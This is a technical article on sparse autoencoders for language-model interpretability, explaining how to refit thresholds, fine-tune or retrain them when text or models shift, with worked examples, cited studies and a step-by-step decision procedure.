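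A researcher could apply the ceiling on firing rates to a finished SAE. With a ceiling of 10%, a French latent that fires at a rate of 0.1% on English pages could fire a hundred times as often on French text before its offset changed. It would still miss many French words, but far fewer than if it were held to its old rate. The researcher would have to drop the rule for raising offsets, since a latent with nothing to detect in the new text should not fire.

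### Which target?

The old L0 is a reasonable target when the number of active latents has to be limited, for example because a person can inspect only 32 per token. It also suits comparisons between architectures at equal counts. But there is no particular reason to expect the old L0 to describe the new text. For the source code and server logs in the earlier example, refitting the threshold to match the count for web pages would hide a real difference in content.

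Another choice is to fix the reconstruction error and let the number of active features vary. *Sensitivity-Aware Thresholding and Token Routing for Activation Sparsification in Large Language Models* (2026) does something similar for feed-forward layers. It estimates the error each candidate threshold causes on calibration data and keeps only those whose error is within a limit, then adjusts the limit until the whole model reaches the desired sparsity. The equivalent for an SAE is to use the highest threshold at which it reconstructs the new text as well as it reconstructed the old text with the old threshold.

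There may be no threshold at which the SAE reconstructs the new data as well as the data it was trained on. Kissane and colleagues' chat-trained SAE reconstructed the Pile less well than chat data, even though it already kept every positive pre-activation. For a TopK-trained SAE, lowering the threshold too far can even increase the error, as Gao and colleagues found when they raised the number of active features well above its training value.

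With a JumpReLU SAE, a researcher can hold constant how much a borderline activation improves the reconstruction, instead of the total error. The researcher freezes the weights and offsets and continues training only the thresholds on new text, with the same loss and $\lambda$. Each threshold settles where a borderline activation again improves the reconstruction by $\lambda$ on average. The number of active features can rise if concepts become more common and their activations remain useful. The inputs need rescaling first, because inputs 10% longer have squared errors 21% larger, which makes the same $\lambda$ a weaker penalty. This method also needs a lot of data. With a window of 0.001 and a density of 0.05 at the threshold, it takes 2 million tokens to get 100 borderline examples for one latent.

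Labelled examples are the best guide for setting the threshold of a latent intended as a detector. The researcher picks the threshold that best balances missed and false activations on half of the labelled documents, then tests it on the other half. With 100 test tokens that contain the concept, a detection rate of 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points. Measuring the rate of false activations takes far more tokens, because at a rate of 0.1%, 10,000 tokens without the concept give only about ten false activations. Labels for a few latents provide little information about the thresholds of the other 16,000, so this method suits a monitor for one concept better than a general description of the text.

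### How much new data does a refit need?

Counts on tokens from the same document tend to resemble each other, so the number of documents matters more than the number of tokens. Suppose a researcher measures the mean count in each of 100 equally long documents, and these means have a standard deviation of 8. The standard error of the overall average is

$$\frac{8}{\sqrt{100}} = 0.8$$

An average of 32 then has a 95% interval of about 30.4 to 33.6. Treating 100,000 tokens from these documents as independent would make the average look far more precise than it is. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 1 would take about 250 documents.

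The resulting uncertainty in the threshold depends on how many pre-activations lie near it. In the earlier example of two SAEs, the densities at the threshold summed to 100 in one and to 5 in the other. An error of 0.8 in the count corresponds to a threshold error of 0.008 in the first SAE and 0.16 in the second.

Fitting thresholds for individual latents takes much more text. A latent that fires on one token in 512 fires about 100 times in 51,000 tokens, but one that fires on one token in 100,000 takes about 10 million tokens to fire that often. If the firings were independent, 100 of them would be enough to estimate the firing rate to within about 10%. But rare concepts often appear several times in one document, and if the 100 firings came in 20 bursts of five, the error would be about 22%. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead only after 10 million tokens without a firing. In a refit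 on a smaller sample, a rare latent can easily look dead.

A refit can therefore make a small error worse. *Activation-Energy Pruning for Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example from networks whose units fire when their input reaches a fixed threshold. After pruning, the researchers used 2,000 new samples to re-estimate the average and spread that normalise each layer's inputs. This helped only when they had pruned more than about 40% of the network. At lower levels, the noise in the new estimates did more harm than the small shift they corrected. For an SAE, if the old and new average counts of active latents each have a standard error of 0.8, the difference between them has a standard error of 1.1. A gap of 9 latents is then clearly real, but a gap of 1 could easily be noise and doesn't justify a refit.

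### The missing experiment

A limited search of the literature up to October 2026 found no controlled test of recalibrating only an SAE's thresholds on shifted data. The closest evidence comes from thresholds on other parts of language models.

*Prox* fits thresholds on 20,480 tokens of Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers, and applies them unchanged to five question-answering and reasoning datasets. Averaged over ten models, thresholds set to skip 70% of the feed-forward computation skipped 68.33%, leaving about 6% more computation than intended. The average could hide larger changes in opposite directions. An SAE's threshold is also much further out in the tail. *Prox* finds that its neurons' values roughly follow a Laplace distribution, whose tails are exponential. If such values grow by 10%, a threshold that kept 30% of them will keep 12% more values than before, but one that kept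 one in 512 will keep 76% more.

*BLASST* (2025) tests recalibration directly, but on attention, the part of a model that weighs earlier tokens against each other, rather than on an SAE. With a target of skipping 50% of the work, a fixed threshold skipped 23% on texts of 4,000 tokens and 75% on texts of 64,000. Attention weights for a token add up to one, so they tend to get smaller as the text gets longer. Setting the threshold to a fitted constant divided by the text's length kept the skipped share within 1.2% of the target on average. This worked because text length was a known cause of the change in the weights and its effect was predictable. Input rescaling is the closest equivalent for an SAE.

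A direct test for SAEs would need no new SAE training. It could use existing BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs with frozen weights, and two kinds of text, such as web pages and medical notes. The researchers would split each collection by document into one part for fitting thresholds and another for testing, and then compare:

- the old threshold
- a threshold refitted on fresh text of the old kind, to measure the noise of refitting
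- a pooled threshold refitted on the new text to the old L0
- rescaled inputs with the old threshold
- thresholds matched to old firing rates
- for JumpReLU, thresholds retrained with the old $\lambda$

Tests of refitting would measure L0, reconstruction error and, for a few dozen labelled concepts, the rates of missed and false activations in each condition. Multiplying the old activations by 1.1 would serve as a control, because rescaling should restore the original result exactly. Running the original text through a changed model would separate the effects of changes in the model from those of changes in content.

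Labelled concepts would be the most important check on a refit to the old L0. If the refit removed mostly false activations, the old threshold was too low for the new text. If it removed correct activations just as often, the active-feature count had risen because the new text contained more of the concepts that the features detect.

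## When is a new threshold not enough?

Refitting the threshold can repair an SAE whose directions still fit the new activations. If the model now uses different directions, or the text contains concepts that the SAE never learned, refitting can restore the number of active features, but the reconstruction stays poor. The researcher then has to change the encoder and decoder, either by fine-tuning the SAE or by training a new one.

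Refitting a threshold changes neither the SAE's directions nor the encoder's ranking of latents. If latent A scores 1.2 on a token and latent B scores 0.9, no shared threshold can keep B and drop A. Giving each latent its own threshold can, but it doesn't change how a latent ranks tokens. If a latent for a drug name scores 2.4 and 0.9 on two tokens that mention the drug, and 1.3 on one that doesn't, any threshold low enough to include both mentions also includes the unrelated token.

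Changing the threshold also doesn't change the values of the activations that pass it. If the encoder overestimates a latent by a third on the new data, that latent's contribution to the reconstruction will be a third too large at any threshold it passes.

### An old dictionary in two dimensions

Gupte and colleagues work out what it costs to keep an old dictionary in the case of a linear autoencoder, which has no threshold or other activation rule. It describes each activation by $k$ numbers, fewer than the $D$ numbers in the activation itself, and reconstructs the activation from those. If the activations have mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the average squared error is

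$$\mathcal{L}(P; \Sigma) = \operatorname{tr}\left[(I - P)\,\Sigma\right]$$

where $P$ projects an activation onto the space that the $k$ decoder directions span. The error is simply the variance that lies outside this space. The best dictionary therefore spans the $k$ perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most.

When the activations change, the best projection may change with them, from $P_{\text{old}}$ to $P_{\text{new}}$. The extra error of the old dictionary, the same $S$ as in the self-training comparison, is then

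$$S = \operatorname{tr}\left[(P_{\text{new}} - P_{\text{old}})\,\Sigma_{\text{new}}\right]$$

In an invented example, each activation is a pair of numbers, and the activations vary along two perpendicular axes with variances of 9 and 1. An autoencoder that keeps only one direction learns the axis with variance 9, so its error is 1.

| New activations | Error, old direction | Error, best direction | Extra error |
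| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Variance of 1 added along both axes | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Axes turned by 10° | 1.24 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Axes turned by 30° | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Axes turned by 60° | 7 | 1 | 6 |

In the second row the variances are 10 and 2, so the first axis is still the best choice. The error has doubled, but a new dictionary would do no better. In any number of dimensions, adding equal variance in every direction doesn't change which directions have the most variance, so the old dictionary remains the best one even as its error grows. A rise in reconstruction error is therefore not enough to show that a dictionary is out of date.

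Turning the axes does make the old direction wrong. The total variance in these rows is still 10 and the mean is still zero, so a researcher who compared only the average squared length and the mean vector of the activations would find nothing. The extra error in the example is $(9 - 1)\sin^2\theta$ for a turn of $\theta$. For the general case, Gupte and colleagues derive the limits

$$(\lambda_k - \lambda_{k+1})\,\|\sin\Theta\|^2 \;\leq\; S \;\leq\; (\lambda_1 - \lambda_D)\,\|\sin\Theta\|^2$$

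$\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_D$ are the new variances in descending order, and $\|\sin\Theta\|^2$ is the sum of the squared sines of the angles between the old space and the best new one. A large turn doesn't always mean a large loss of variance. If the two variances were 9 and 8.9, a slight change in the data could turn the best direction by 90°, but the old direction would capture only 0.1 less variance than the new one.

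Adding a threshold to the autoencoder wouldn't help after a turn of 30°. Whatever the threshold lets through still lies along the old direction, so the error can't fall below 3, while a new direction brings it down to 1.

The discussion so far concerns linear autoencoders that keep fewer directions than the activations have dimensions. An SAE with 12,288 latents for 768-dimensional activations usually has enough directions to span the whole space, so after a rotation it may need extra latents rather than have a permanent error. Suppose an SAE for two-dimensional activations has one latent along each axis, and a concept adds a component of length 10 along the first axis. The first latent reconstructs this component exactly with an activation of 10. If the component rotates 30° toward the second axis, the two pre-activations become 8.7 and 5. A threshold of 6 keeps only the first and leaves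 a squared error of 25, while a threshold of 4 keeps both and leaves no error but uses two latents for one concept.

Refitting the threshold moves an SAE along its dictionary's sparsity–reconstruction curve for the new data. In this example, the SAE can use one latent with an error of 25 or two latents with no error. Using one latent with no error again requires a new direction in the dictionary.

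### From a base model to its chat version

When Kissane and colleagues compared chat data with the Pile, they used the same model for both. In earlier work they had changed the model instead of the text. They trained one SAE on a base model and another on its chat version, both on text from the Pile, and ran each SAE on both models. These SAEs used an L1 penalty and had no separately fitted threshold.

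Their main test used the middle of Mistral-7B, with about 131,000 latents per SAE. When they replaced the chat model's activations with the base SAE's reconstructions, the chat model predicted text almost as well as it did with the chat SAE's. But the base SAE had a higher L0, and at equal L0 it would probably have done worse than the chat SAE.

Reporting prediction loss as a share of the loss recovered can also hide modest differences. The chat model's loss was 1.70 with its real activations and 10.37 with the activations set to zero, so an SAE that adds 0.1 to the loss still recovers about 99% of the difference. The researchers call zeroing a very unrealistic baseline for the residual stream.

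They left out activations with unusually large norms, which neither SAE could reconstruct when applied to the other model. They also tested both SAEs on about 50 Alpaca instructions with the chat model's answers. Both reconstructed these less well than text from the Pile, and the base SAE again did almost as well as the chat SAE. The chat SAE had been trained on the chat model's activations, but only on text from the Pile, and this did not prepare it for conversations.

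The results for Qwen 1.5 0.5B were similar, but on Gemma v1 2B the SAEs did not transfer. The researchers attribute this to an unusually large difference between the weights of the base model and its chat version. Comparing the weights takes little compute, so a researcher can do it before running any SAE.

They then fine-tuned the Mistral base SAE on the chat model's activations for 5 million tokens from the Pile. Training the chat SAE from scratch had taken 800 million tokens, 160 times as many, but only ten times as many weight updates, because fine-tuning used smaller batches. The fine-tuned SAE reconstructed the activations about as well as the one trained from scratch, and this time the averages included the large-norm activations. The counts were again unequal, but the difference favours the fine-tuned SAE, whose L0 was notably lower.

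This experiment was a first attempt with untuned settings on one layer of one model. The researchers did not check whether the fine-tuned latents were as interpretable. Fine-tuning saves training only if a base SAE already exists, and the one used here took 800 million tokens to train.

### Retraining on the right text

Google DeepMind trained its first chat SAEs in Gemma Scope on a chat model's activations, but the text was ordinary pretraining data formatted as user prompts, with none of the model's own responses. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to fix this in two ways, by training new SAEs on chat data alone and by fine-tuning the existing ones on chat data. They judged the results mainly by how well a classifier built on the latents detected prompts with harmful intent, including prompts disguised by jailbreaks that were not in the classifier's training data.

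Both remedies improved the classifiers by about the same amount, so Smith and colleagues recommend fine-tuning, which is easier. They also tried resetting some of the latents at random before fine-tuning, in case the existing ones were too closely tied to their old concepts. Resetting did not improve the classifiers any further, and it could lower the latents' interpretability scores.

Fine-tuning closed only about half the gap between these classifiers and a linear classifier on the model's raw activations, which was nearly perfect. Even a classifier that used the SAE's whole reconstruction lost some accuracy on the unfamiliar prompts. It scored 0.048 below the raw-activation classifier with the original SAE and 0.039 below with a fine-tuned one, so fine-tuning recovered about a fifth of the loss. The improvement over the original SAEs was clearest at low L0. Smith and colleagues compared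 the training methods on classification and interpretability, but not on reconstruction at a shared L0. Their results show that chat data make the latents more useful for this task, but can't separate the effect of new directions from that of a different number of active latents.

In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, using layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models. Their target L0 was 20 for the 2-billion-parameter model and ranged from 20 to about 650 for the 9-billion-parameter one. At every L0, the medical SAEs explained roughly 15–20% more variance than the Gemma Scope SAEs, which were trained on general text.

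The comparison uses sparsity–reconstruction curves, so a higher active-feature count can't explain the gain. It also suggests that refitting the thresholds would not have been enough, because if the general SAEs reconstruct worse at every L0, moving one to a different L0 is unlikely to close the gap. However, O'Neill and colleagues didn't test a refit, and Gemma Scope's thresholds for individual latents might have worked better if adjusted to medical text.

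Part of the medical SAEs' 15–20% advantage may also come from familiarity with the collection they were trained on. O'Neill and colleagues used 49 million of its roughly 50 million tokens for training and don't describe a separate test set. They also put every question into the same format, which the medical SAEs could learn and the general ones had never seen. They report no results for the medical SAEs on general text, where a narrow dictionary should do worse.

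They also tested how much of the reconstruction error a linear map could predict from the activation. It could predict less in the medical SAEs than in the general ones, which they took as a sign that the medical SAEs had missed fewer directions. This is at most suggestive, because in the linear autoencoder above, such a map would predict all of the error even with the best possible dictionary.

How a researcher feeds text to the model also matters. SAE pipelines commonly join documents together and cut the result into blocks of, say, 2,048 tokens. A token's activation depends on the tokens before it, which in such a block can come from an unrelated document. In *Breaking the Block*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose FAST, a method for instruction-tuned models that passes each conversation through the model separately. They compared it with block training on the same conversations and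 on the Pile, using about 41 million tokens each time.

The errors below, converted from the logarithms in the paper, are for ReLU SAEs at layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The test text consists of conversations. Special tokens are markers such as those that separate speakers' turns.

| Training text | Fed to the model | Squared error, all tokens | Squared error, special tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
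| The Pile | In blocks | 4.0 | 36.7 |
| Conversations | In blocks | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Conversations | One at a time | 2.6 | 1.6 |

Most of the improvement comes from using conversations. Keeping the conversations separate lowers the overall error by another 6% and the error on special tokens by 45%.

Li and colleagues did not match sparsity across their three methods. They used the same penalty coefficient for all of them, which can produce different numbers of active latents on different data, and their evaluation measures don't include L0. The missing counts matter most for their JumpReLU SAEs. At layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the error of the JumpReLU SAE trained with FAST is about 17,000 times smaller than that of the corresponding ReLU SAE. An error that small suggests that very many latents were active, in which case we can learn little about sparse dictionaries from the result.

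A modest difference in L0 could account for the 6%. Still, a researcher who collects activations for a refit or for fine-tuning loses little by separating the documents, if people will use the model on separate documents.

### Do the latents keep their meaning?

Refitting the threshold doesn't change a latent's direction or the order in which it ranks tokens. An explanation of what the latent responds to will mostly remain valid, although a lower threshold may add weak activations that the explanation doesn't cover. Fine-tuning keeps each latent's number but may change both its encoder weights and its direction, so the explanation may no longer hold. Any monitor or list of safety-relevant latents that refers to them by number then needs checking again.

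The self-training experiments on Pythia-160M showed that good reconstruction isn't enough to establish that a latent's explanation still holds. A researcher can check this more directly by computing the cosine between the latent's decoder directions before and after fine-tuning, then running the old and new SAEs on the same text and counting how often the latent fires on the same tokens. If the model has changed too, each SAE should run on its corresponding version. A latent whose direction has barely changed and that fires on nearly the same tokens can provisionally keep its explanation.

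The latents of an SAE trained from scratch don't line up with those of an existing SAE, since they come in a new order and some have no counterpart. O'Neill and colleagues paired Gemma Scope's latents with those of their medical SAEs by finding the one-to-one matching with the highest cosine similarity, once for the encoder and once for the decoder. Most latents with a close match in the decoder also had one in the encoder, but a smaller group had different partners in the two matchings. A researcher shouldn't transfer an explanation between latents that are paired in only one of the matchings.

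Re-explaining latents takes time. O'Neill and colleagues automatically scored at most 1,000 latents per SAE, which is about 1.5% of an SAE with 65,536 latents, and skipped any with fewer than 250 examples. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting interpretability scores by how often each latent fires, since an uninterpretable latent does more harm if it is active on many tokens. By the same reasoning, the latents that fire most often on the new text should be re-explained first.

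Fine-tuning the SAE also makes L0 harder to compare between models. If a researcher uses the old SAE on the old model and a fine-tuned one on the new model, a difference in L0 may come from the SAEs rather than the models. To compare two models or two kinds of text, a single SAE trained on both may be more useful than a separate SAE adapted to each.

### A decision procedure

These costs are a reason to try a refit first, even when a new dictionary seems likely to be necessary.

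1. **Measure.** Compute L0 and the reconstruction error on held-out text of the old kind and on the new text, with the existing threshold. If the differences are no larger than sampling error, change nothing.
2. **Refit.** Correct any difference in the scale of the activations, choose a target L0 for the new text, and fit the threshold on half of the new documents.
3. **Measure again.** Use the other half of the documents, and try several thresholds around the chosen one to see what the old dictionary can do at each count. If the reconstruction is good enough at an acceptable L0, stop here.
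4. **Fine-tune if the error remains.** Start with a few million tokens of the new text, run through the model that will be in use. Compare the result with the refitted SAE at the same L0, on documents that neither has seen.
5. **Retrain if fine-tuning falls short.** A new SAE can have more latents and much more training data. But if fine-tuning barely reduced the error, the new activations may be harder for any dictionary of that size, and a new SAE of the same width may be no better.
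6. **Check the latents.** After step 4 or 5, compare the latents with the old ones and explain again those that have changed.

Suppose the hospital researcher with 41 active latents on discharge notes follows these steps. The table gives two possible outcomes, with invented figures for explained variance.

| | L0, first case | Explained variance, first case | L0, second case | Explained variance, second case |
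| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web pages, old threshold | 32 | 85% | 32 | 85% |
| Notes, old threshold | 41 | 83% | 41 | 76% |
| Notes, refitted threshold | 32 | 84% | 32 | 73% |
| Notes, fine-tuned SAE | – | – | 32 | 82% |

In the first case, the nine extra latents made the reconstruction slightly worse. Removing them brings the reconstruction score to within one point of the score for web pages, so the researcher can keep the old dictionary and its explanations.

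In the second case, the refit restores the count but lowers the explained variance, so the extra latents were partly making up for directions that the SAE lacks. Fine-tuning recovers nine of the twelve points at the same L0, but the researcher then has to check up to 12,288 latents again. That work may be worthwhile for a general description of the notes, but if a monitor depends on a single latent, refitting that latent's threshold on labelled notes may be enough.
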